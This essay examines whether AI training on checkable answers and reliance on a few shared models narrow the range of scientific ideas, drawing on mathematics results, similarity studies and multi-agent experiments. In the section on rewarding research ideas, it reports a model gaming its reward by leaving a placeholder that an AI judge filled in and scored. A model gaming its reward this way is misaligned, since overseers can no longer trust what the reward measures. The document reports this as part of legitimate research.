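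RLVR could still have an indirect effect through imitation. The Think line lost 62% of its diversity when it was trained on answers from two reasoning models, one of which, R1, DeepSeek had trained with RLVR. The four distilled models in the study of human disagreement also learned from R1. If RLVR narrowed the range of a teacher's answers, models trained on those answers could become narrower too, without any RLVR of their own, and a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute the loss to imitation. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers a teacher wrote before its RLVR stage and the other with answers it wrote afterwards.

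## AI-assisted research and results that experts did not expect

Some AI systems now read papers, propose hypotheses, run code and write up the results. Premise 5 is true only if scientists rely on such systems, and the premise matters for science only if the systems tend to avoid unpopular hypotheses. There is a detailed argument that they do, but several results in mathematics since May 2026 are evidence against it.

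### The argument that AI scientists follow the consensus

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* uses the term "AI scientist" for a language model with tools such as literature search, memory and a second model that criticises its ideas. It argues that such a system learns a field's consensus twice. The model is first trained on published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and favour accepted theory. Preference training then pushes it towards answers that human raters find familiar, and expert raters have read the same papers.

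Its main example is the search for better solid electrolytes. The two well-known families are the garnet-type oxide LLZO and the NASICON compounds. Laboratories that took advice from a model with this bias would spend their time on materials that already get most of the attention. Measurements support only some steps of this argument.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Papers leave out useful failures | Measured: a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists |
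| Preference training makes answers less varied | Measured, but not on scientific hypotheses |
| Expert raters favour well-known chemistry | Conjectured |
| Different models propose similar hypotheses | Measured with 12 models |
| Critics and search tools cannot restore the variety | Mostly conjectured: in one study, the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the added tools for 1.5%, but this concerns success, not variety |
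| AI scientists favour LLZO and NASICON | Conjectured |

For the fourth step, the researchers gave models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and each model proposed ten hypotheses to extend each paper. For the materials papers, on a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity in meaning was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between those from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6.

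Some similarity was inevitable, because every hypothesis had to extend the same paper. Measuring how much variety is missing would require the same figures for human scientists, and identifying which training stage removed it would require them for the models before preference training. Twelve models could also agree on an unusual idea, so similar hypotheses aren't necessarily conventional. The experiment did not count how often models recommend LLZO or NASICON.

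The argument does not include RLVR as a cause of any of this. One of its proposed remedies is to train AI scientists with scientific simulators as verifiers, which would mean more training on checkable answers.

### A geometry conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so the grid has about 2n such pairs.

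A large grid can do better with a longer distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, two points are 5 apart if one is 3 steps across and 4 steps up from the other. Points 5 steps apart along a row or column also count. Counting every direction, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, and the number of pairs at distance 1 rises to about 6n. The distance √65 gives 16 directions and about 8n pairs, because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Larger grids allow distances with still more directions, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough.

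In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, but for large enough n it exceeds the extra factor from the square grid.

The model's construction generalises the grid. Each grid point can be treated as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many larger number systems of this kind behave like grids in spaces with more dimensions. The proof uses one in which a great many steps have length exactly 1 when projected onto the plane. It then projects a finite block of that grid, and any two points separated by one of these steps form a unit pair. Erdős found distances with many directions by using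 more and more prime numbers in a single number system, whereas the new proof uses ever larger number systems with a fixed set of primes.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof and published their reactions with it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experts probably believed the conjecture. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, had thought about the problem a little but never about disproving it. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample without success. Thomas Bloom thinks that most of the human effort went into proving the conjecture, and that Erdős grew more confident as decades passed without a better construction. The situation resembles that of the communities in premise 1, because the lack of a counterexample made the conjecture seem more likely to be true even though few people were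 searching for one.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems, but the model seems to have chosen the direction. Gowers says that no human intervened once the model had the problem. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's reasoning, found that a large majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample. The model therefore *pursued* the minority hypothesis, in the sense used earlier, rather than just listing it. Shankar suggests that the model had good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a predisposition to attempt constructions, or some combination of these. A predisposition to constructions would help mainly when a conjecture is false, so it is not the same as open-mindedness.

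Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the disproof:

1. to spend a lot of time on the problem;
2. to try seriously to disprove the conjecture;
3. to think it worth the effort to extend Erdős's construction to other number systems;
4. to know the relevant number theory well enough to finish the argument.

The second was a large part of the difficulty. Gowers imagines giving an expert a series of hints, starting with the hint to look for a counterexample. This hint takes only one bit to write down, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it gives more than one bit of information to someone who believes the conjecture. If an expert thinks there is a 5% chance the conjecture is false, learning that it is false provides log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine mathematicians' expertise could have found a counterexample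 in a similar amount of time if someone had asked them to look for one, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to ask without the model's proof.

A computer has also checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version written in the proof-checking language Lean. This version assumes two older theorems, and the researchers checked the statements of both against the original sources.

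### A counterexample in algebra and faster algorithms

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches volumes near each point. If this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, different inputs that are very close together always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, inputs that are far apart must then give different outputs too, so the rule can be reversed.

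The counterexample is a rule that turns three numbers into three others, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A short calculation confirms this, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a general polynomial of this degree has 120 adjustable coefficients, while about 1,300 equations must hold for the determinant to be constant. He thinks brute force is highly unlikely to have found the rule.

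People had a larger role here than in the unit distance case. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the rule. It is also less clear that the answer was a minority view, because Tao does not discuss what specialists had expected.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because no counterexample had been found. The reply probably reflects what that model had learned before the discovery. Even so, it was still reporting the old position after another Claude model had helped to overturn it.

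On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights two of them, faster algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The best earlier algorithms took about n log n steps, where n is the number of digits or samples. The new ones take about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. For a million samples, the saving is less than one part in a trillion, so the algorithms matter only for theory.

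Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible running time for integer multiplication. He adds that most of the other remarkable results in the release were at least "supposed to be true", unlike the faster algorithm. Such beliefs can have a weak basis. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a 1976 algorithm that finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some people thought this was optimal, and the post suggests that 1.5 seemed a natural limit because it is such a neat number. In 2020 researchers lowered the 1.5 factor by 10⁻³⁶.

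Lean has checked some of the 372 results. Two weeks after the release, Harvey judged the multiplication bound plausible, though he had not yet checked most of the details. In November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes a minimum of about n√(log n) operations in the standard model of computation. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean version of this proof. In the same release, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this contradicts a long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

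It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff asked for faster algorithms or left the direction to the system. The results in the October release did not consistently support unpopular answers. Aaronson says that most experts expected the opposite of one result about quantum computers. He says that another result, about whether random choices help computers with little memory, was never in serious doubt.

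### What the training contributed

These results refute the claim that AI systems cannot reach conclusions that most experts reject. They are much weaker evidence about RLVR, because the companies have not published the details of how they trained these models, and nobody can compare them with otherwise identical models that skipped RLVR. The training may have made the models much better at proofs while narrowing the range of approaches they try. A narrower but more skilful model could easily solve more open problems than a broader, weaker one.

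The number of attempts matters too. Daniel Litt, another of Alon's coauthors, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems. If a model tries the unpopular direction in only one attempt out of fifty, there is a 98% chance that it will do so at least once in 200 attempts, and one valid proof is enough. Wood also warns that a success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Measuring a bias towards consensus would require giving a system many conjectures, some true and some false, and recording whether it tried to prove or disprove each one.

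Mathematics may also be the field where RLVR does the least harm to minority views. An exact verifier rewards the right answer regardless of what experts believe, so the training might teach a model to ignore expert opinion. In a field where the answer key records experts' judgment, the same training would teach the model to agree with them. Nobody has tested this explanation.

AI systems have another advantage that does not depend on how varied their ideas are. Gowers points out that they can try hard to prove statements that are probably false, because time is less of a constraint for them than for people. A mathematician who spends five years on a hopeless conjecture may damage their career. In the models of scientific communities, the risk to individuals was one of the main reasons too few people tested the unpopular theory, and AI could reduce that risk wherever the test itself requires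 few resources.

### When a test takes months

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* accepts that AI can work autonomously in mathematics and limits its argument to the natural sciences, because results there are slower and harder to check. A proof assistant checks a proof or reports an error within seconds. In materials science, the paper explains, a quantum-mechanical calculation can take hours and only estimates whether a material is stable, and making the material can take months. Even then, the result needs interpretation, since a low conductivity reading could come from the material itself, the boundaries between its crystal grains or the electrodes.

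Suppose a system proposes 1,000 unpopular hypotheses, of which 2% are true. If it can prove the true ones, a proof checker will identify those 20 and reject the rest with almost no effort. If the only test is instead an experiment that confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, it would confirm 16 true hypotheses and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments also has to choose which hypotheses to test. That choice depends on how likely each one seems beforehand, so a bias towards the consensus has far more influence in experimental research than in mathematics.

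AI systems already propose far more candidates than researchers have tested. The AI system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but when its developers published the work, other researchers had independently made only 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. The rest may still be possible to make.

Unexpected evidence is also harder to recognise when it is ambiguous. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern with fivefold symmetry, which accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but he won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That is speculation, but the paper also cites a study of more than 25,000 AI agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and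 revised their beliefs in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. These results suggest that an agent may keep its first hypothesis even when an experiment counts against it, but they do not show whether RLVR is responsible.

Where testing is slow, laboratories may use another model to decide which ideas to test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models to predict which of two ideas for an AI method would score better on a benchmark. Accuracy was 77% with supervised fine-tuning, 71% with RLVR, and 61% for GPT-5 without this training. The training labels came from actual results, not experts' opinions, which should limit bias towards popular ideas. But they covered only ideas that someone had already tested and published.

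A filter that picks the better of two ideas 71% of the time could still lose many good ideas. If the best of 32 ideas had to win five comparisons in a row, it would win all five only 18% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the best idea should be easier to recognise when its rival is much weaker.

### Rewarding models for research ideas

Developers can also train models to propose research ideas, with another model's judgment as the reward. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose solutions to research questions taken from published machine learning papers. A panel of three AI judges compared each proposal with the corresponding paper. The reward was 1 if the main method matched and 0 otherwise, so a good idea that differed from the published one received no reward.

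Experts rated proposals for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the ideas of a model trained on checkable answers more novel, even though such training seems likely to make a model more conventional.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

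Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the final model wrote ten ideas for each question and chose the one it rated most novel. In a separate test with an AI judge, novelty scores rose from 3.77 to 4.14 without this selection and to 4.28 with it. When the judge compared ideas from different systems directly, the trained model's ideas ranked near the bottom for feasibility, while the starting model's ranked first.

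These ratings apply to one idea at a time, so they cannot show whether the ideas became more alike. A model that proposed the same fashionable technique for every question could score well on novelty each time.

During development, the model also learned to cheat the reward by writing a placeholder where its idea should have been. The judge, which could see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea and then awarded a point for the match. Salimi and colleagues eventually built a panel that accepted no false matches in a test of 177 examples, but it recognised only 30% of the true matches. A model that rediscovered the published idea would therefore often receive no point.

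Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Liberates*, measured diversity. They used a large model to write research plans from the papers that a target paper cites. For the "Hindsight" plans, the large model also saw a summary of the target paper and reconstructed a path to it. For the "Foresight" plans, it proposed new directions. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on one of the two kinds of plan, without showing them the target papers.

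In all eight models tested, Hindsight training produced more varied plans than Foresight training on every measure, and their quality was 2% higher. The difference in variety may be surprising, since the Foresight examples did not have to lead to a known result. The Hindsight examples were about 40% longer, which may have affected the similarity scores. Reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward added little, raising the average quality of one model's plans from 2.51 to 2.53 out of 5.

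The source of the ideas could explain the difference. The Hindsight plans ended with results from tens of thousands of published papers, whereas every Foresight plan ended with an idea from the same large model. If so, a model can learn more varied ideas from the work of many researchers than from ideas that a single AI system invents freely, even when its training examples lead to known results.

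## Many researchers relying on the same few models

Suppose 20 researchers are working on the same open question, and each asks a different adviser for ideas. Each adviser has a 10% chance of mentioning a particular minority hypothesis. If the advisers answer independently, the chance that no researcher hears of the hypothesis is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 researchers instead get the same answer from one model, and that answer also has a 10% chance of including the hypothesis, the chance that no researcher hears of it is 90%.

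On average, two researchers hear of the hypothesis in both cases, but when everyone gets the same answer, either all of them hear of it or none do. Studying researchers individually would not reveal this problem, because each has a 10% chance of hearing of the hypothesis in both cases.

### Three levels of diversity

The 90% risk arises because the researchers share one answer. If they share only the model, and each gets a fresh response with a one-in-ten chance of mentioning the hypothesis, the risk is the same as with 20 separate advisers.

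| Source of the ideas | Chance that nobody hears of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 20 independent advisers | 12% |
| One model, with a fresh response for each researcher | 12% |
| Four independent models, each giving one answer to five researchers | 66% |
| One model that gives everyone the same answer | 90% |

Ideas can vary within one model's responses, between models, and among the people who use them, and each kind of variation can change without the others. If twenty models each mostly proposed a single hypothesis, but the hypothesis differed from model to model, researchers who used them all would still see many ideas. If every company copied the same model, and that model gave varied responses, the models would no longer differ from each other but each would still give varied responses. Even if no model changed, researchers' ideas could become more alike if they all switched to the same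 model or all picked the first hypothesis it listed.

Whether RLVR makes models more alike depends on how it narrows each one. If each model loses one of two equally good methods by chance, separately trained models will lose different ones, and the research community keeps both. Chance matters much less when one answer earns a higher average reward. For the patient with the cough, every developer whose verifier accepts one diagnosis per case trains a model to say "tuberculosis". If 20 doctors each took the first answer from a different one of these models, none would hear of pneumonia, even if the developers shared no data or code. If each model instead named diagnoses in proportion to their probabilities, the chance that all 20 doctors missed pneumonia would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

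### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 responses per request from each model and scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

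These scores are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired responses, but random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they have little reason to be similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison with responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas. But an average of 0.71 between two models is about what responses with different ideas would score.

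Similarity scores barely reflect disagreement, as with the answers about conscription. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added.

Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and in 90.2% of those from the 43 original models, none of which was among the 15. The responses are clearly similar, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how often people given the same request would do so. Schaeffer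 and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Metaphors and mottos are also very different from scientific hypotheses. The closest evidence is the earlier test with materials science papers, where using ten models instead of one widened the range of hypotheses only slightly.

### The range of facts that users see

Two long answers can share a main idea and still contain different facts. To measure the range of facts, Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy and the Berlin Wall. They used the same 200 prompts for every topic, based on real users' requests, to imitate many people asking in their own words. A language model split the responses into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims for each topic,

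exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. Four equally common claims give a value of 4. If one of them makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the value is 2.6.

Between 2023 and 2025, this number rose in the Gemma and OpenAI families and in all but the largest Llama models, and stayed roughly level in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621. The first 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is probably an underestimate for the web as a whole because 40 pages cover only part of it. Letting models consult web pages before answering added about 660 on average.

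Small models made more varied claims than large ones, but the method counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of that variety may be errors. The mix of claims also differed considerably between model families, which suggests that consulting several models is more useful for collecting facts than the similarity scores imply.

For topics specific to one country, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more than the local one for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so users who ask in other languages might get different facts. Still, a model can make thousands of different claims while leaving out most of what one community knows.

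The upward trend is evidence against the idea that recent training narrows everything a model writes, since RLVR became common during those years. But like *HypoSpace*, the study did not compare any model before and after RLVR.

### Feedback from models' own output

Some developers plan to have groups of models generate hypotheses together with little human involvement. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such groups keep saying new things. They ran three conversations for each of five models, with three copies of the model talking for 1,000 rounds without a set topic or outside information. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversations soon stopped changing much. The average distance in meaning between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19, where 0 means identical.

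None of 13 remedies reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, multiplied one model's vocabulary by about 36, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mixing models from different companies did not help, nor did using versions with less safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded variety made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one turned into different repeated nonsense.

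"Collapse" may be too strong a word for this. A second score, for the breadth of meaning within a stretch of conversation, fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. In a separate comparison on matched topics, people's discussions on Reddit scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations, so the models' conversations were probably narrow almost from the start. The models also had no new papers or experimental results to discuss, which a working research system would have. Late in the conversations, a classifier could still tell which model had written the text, so the models had not all converged on the same point.

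Feedback can also pass through users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues suggest that models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. Over time, this could entrench false beliefs. They support the idea with a mathematical model, simulations, and data from millions of interactions with ChatGPT. In those interactions, the variety of concepts that users discussed dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

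A new version may also attract different users or change what people use it for, so the timing does not prove that the model made people's ideas more alike. If the model did have that effect, users' ideas were becoming more uniform while OpenAI's models were making more varied claims, by Wright and colleagues' measure. Both could be true, because the variety in a model's answers can change separately from the variety in its users' ideas.

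### Effects on published science

If AI makes scientists' ideas more alike, the effect should eventually appear in their papers. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have become more uniform as people have started using language models. However, two papers written in the same style can defend opposite theories, so this evidence doesn't establish that scientists' ideas have become more alike.

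*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since published in Nature) looked at topics instead. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To compare topics, the researchers placed the papers in a mathematical space where papers on related topics are close together. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller extent of this space than samples of other papers. The extent was smaller for AI papers in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists.

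The 4.63% compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. They may also appear closer together just because they share a method. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data was a major factor in which topics attracted AI research, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact had almost no influence. AI methods need data to learn from, so researchers who use them work on topics where data are plentiful.

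A widely shared AI tool can also draw scientists to neglected subjects by providing data that make them easier to study. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave researchers structures for many proteins that they had never mapped. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown a similar rise.

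Neither result shows how RLVR affects science. The AI methods in Hao and colleagues' data are mostly older kinds of machine learning, and their analysis of the period since language models arrived is preliminary. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and is not a chatbot. The studies of similar answers, varied claims and long conversations do concern language models, but they did not isolate the effect of RLVR. They support a concern about monoculture that would remain even if developers stopped training on checkable answers.

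### AI agents on communication networks

In Zollman's simulations, sparse links sometimes helped a community because unlucky results reached fewer of its members. Developers of a group of AI agents could easily use this idea, since they can choose who sees whose results. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, tested something similar with 16 copies of a language model. The copies searched a grid of about 10,000 squares for high payoffs, and each saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The task came from the 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, in which human groups generally did worse when information had further to travel. Across the eight networks, the average distance between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps.

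Longer distances made no clear difference with the standard instructions. When He and colleagues told the agents to choose their first square at random, each extra step reduced the average payoff by about 1.4 points out of 100.

That one-sentence instruction had a much larger effect than the network. Without it, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so a group of 16 learned no more from its first round than a single agent would have. The instruction raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. Depending on difficulty, an agent found a near-perfect square in 25% to 54% of games without the instruction and in 62% to 76% with it. A statistical search program with the same information found one in 91% to 99% of games.

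The agents also copied each other more than people did. Between 77% and 86% of their choices were close to a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for human players. By the last round, the agents were two or three squares apart on average, while people were ten apart.

This experiment does not directly test Zollman's explanation. Each square always gave the same payoff, so no agent could give up on a good square because of bad luck. Every network also had the same number of links, whereas Zollman varied the number. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* mentions another study of language models in which moderately sparse networks did best, so the best network probably depends on the task, as it does for people.

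Reading the work of too few colleagues can also do harm. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 agents a problem they could solve only by combining their clues. The researchers put a confident agent with a wrong answer in the most influential position. The group adopted the wrong answer when the other agents read only the most prominent sources, but its accuracy was 64 percentage points higher when they read more widely. Narrow reading did not cause this failure without the planted agent.

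The effective number of independent opinions in a group explains this result. It is 1/Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the weight of agent i's first opinion in the group's final view. For 24 agents with equal weights, the effective number is 24. If one agent has half the weight and the other 23 share the rest equally, it falls to 3.8. Enlarging the group to 1,000 while that agent keeps half the weight raises it only to 4.0.

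Sparse links can therefore do harm if they all lead to the same source. Twenty researchers who all consult only the same popular model are in a similar position, even if they never speak to each other.

### Agents that hold two theories at once

Scientists tell each other what a theory predicts and how strongly they support it. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) separates these two kinds of message in a model based on the phlogiston dispute. The agents measure how much a material burns, how much gas it absorbs, and how its mass changes. At the start, the theories differ only on mass, which the phlogiston theory predicts will fall and the oxygen theory predicts will rise. Each agent keeps a set of predictions for each theory, which it adjusts as evidence arrives, and separately tracks how strongly it supports each theory.

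An agent's support for oxygen is its log odds, z, which is 0 when it is undecided. In each round, the agent's new value is

(1 − a)z + a z̄ + s,

where z̄ is the average z of the agents it listens to and a is the weight it gives to their support. The last term, s, is positive if the oxygen theory predicted the latest observation better and negative if the phlogiston theory did. Suppose an undecided agent has no useful evidence of its own, while its colleagues stay at z̄ = 5, which means they are 99.3% sure of oxygen. With a = 0.02, the value used in the experiments, the agent is 52.5% sure of oxygen after one round and 96% sure after 50.

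In one experiment, mass rose, but half the agents observed only gas and the other half observed only mass. When the two groups shared their predictions but not their support, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston, the wrong theory, while the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen.

In another experiment, 24 agents first saw evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents still saw the new evidence clearly.

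| What the agents shared after the change | Effect on the 20 agents with weak evidence |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Slightly better predictions, but an even slower move to oxygen than with no sharing |
| Support only | Nearly certain of oxygen by the end |
| Both | An earlier move to oxygen, and better predictions than with support only |

Sharing predictions may have slowed the change of theory because it also improved the phlogiston theory's predictions. Once agents had adjusted that theory to expect a gain in mass, further gains counted less against it.

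Agents that share their support for a theory pass on their conclusion without the evidence for it, as the announcements did in the marble game. Sharing support helped here because the four well-informed agents were right. If their evidence had been misleading, the same messages would presumably have spread the error. Agents also changed theory faster when all of them were linked than when they formed two clusters with a few links between them. The model's agents never lose a theory or choose their own experiments, so, as Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge, the model does not test whether preserving an unpopular theory leads to better science.

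The distinction also matters for what researchers ask of a language model. If a model tells thousands of people which theory it rates most likely, any support the theory gains this way comes from a single source. If it instead explains what each theory predicts, people can reach their own conclusions, but they may be slower to abandon a failing theory.

### The cost of keeping ideas varied

One precaution is to use varied models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied the trade-off with small models. They divided the same training text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a model, then retrained the copies on their pooled output, for ten rounds in all. A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated more over time, and the number of models that gave the best results grew with the number of rounds.

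Variety therefore reduced accuracy at first and improved it later. Mixing 10% of the original human text into every round slowed the deterioration, but varied models kept their advantage. The researchers measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, so the result may not apply to proposing theories. The mixed conversations of Kong and colleagues suggest that varied models may also help little if they only talk to each other. Asking each one separately would at least keep its first answer independent of the others.

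Delayed sharing does the same for people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reports an experiment in which groups whose networks gradually became denser could do better than groups with any fixed network, because members explored alone before they pooled their findings. The random first move in the grid search is a brief version of this, requiring only one round of uninformed choices. Other delays can be much longer. In the earlier simulations with 100 researchers, sparse links made agreement take almost 100 times as long for very little gain in accuracy. In the meantime, researchers also repeat each other's work, and patients may go without a treatment that someone has already found.

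A laboratory could also assign advocates to unpopular hypotheses. Suppose two of the 20 researchers in the opening example have to ask the shared model for alternatives to its first answer. If each request has an independent 50% chance of producing the missing hypothesis, the risk that nobody hears of it falls from 90% to about 23%. This would take a tenth of the group's effort, most of which would go into false ideas.

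Real requests may work less well. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Among the metaphors the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. The share of metaphors they could not classify roughly doubled. An advocate who uses such a prompt may get stranger answers but not more hypotheses.

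An advocate can also be too persuasive, like the confident agent in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Their remedy reduces the weight of any source that receives more than its share of attention. With this rule, accuracy on the problem with the clues rose from 10% to 61% during the discussion. Equal influence works best when everyone's information is equally reliable. If one member knows more, the rule limits how much the others can learn from them.
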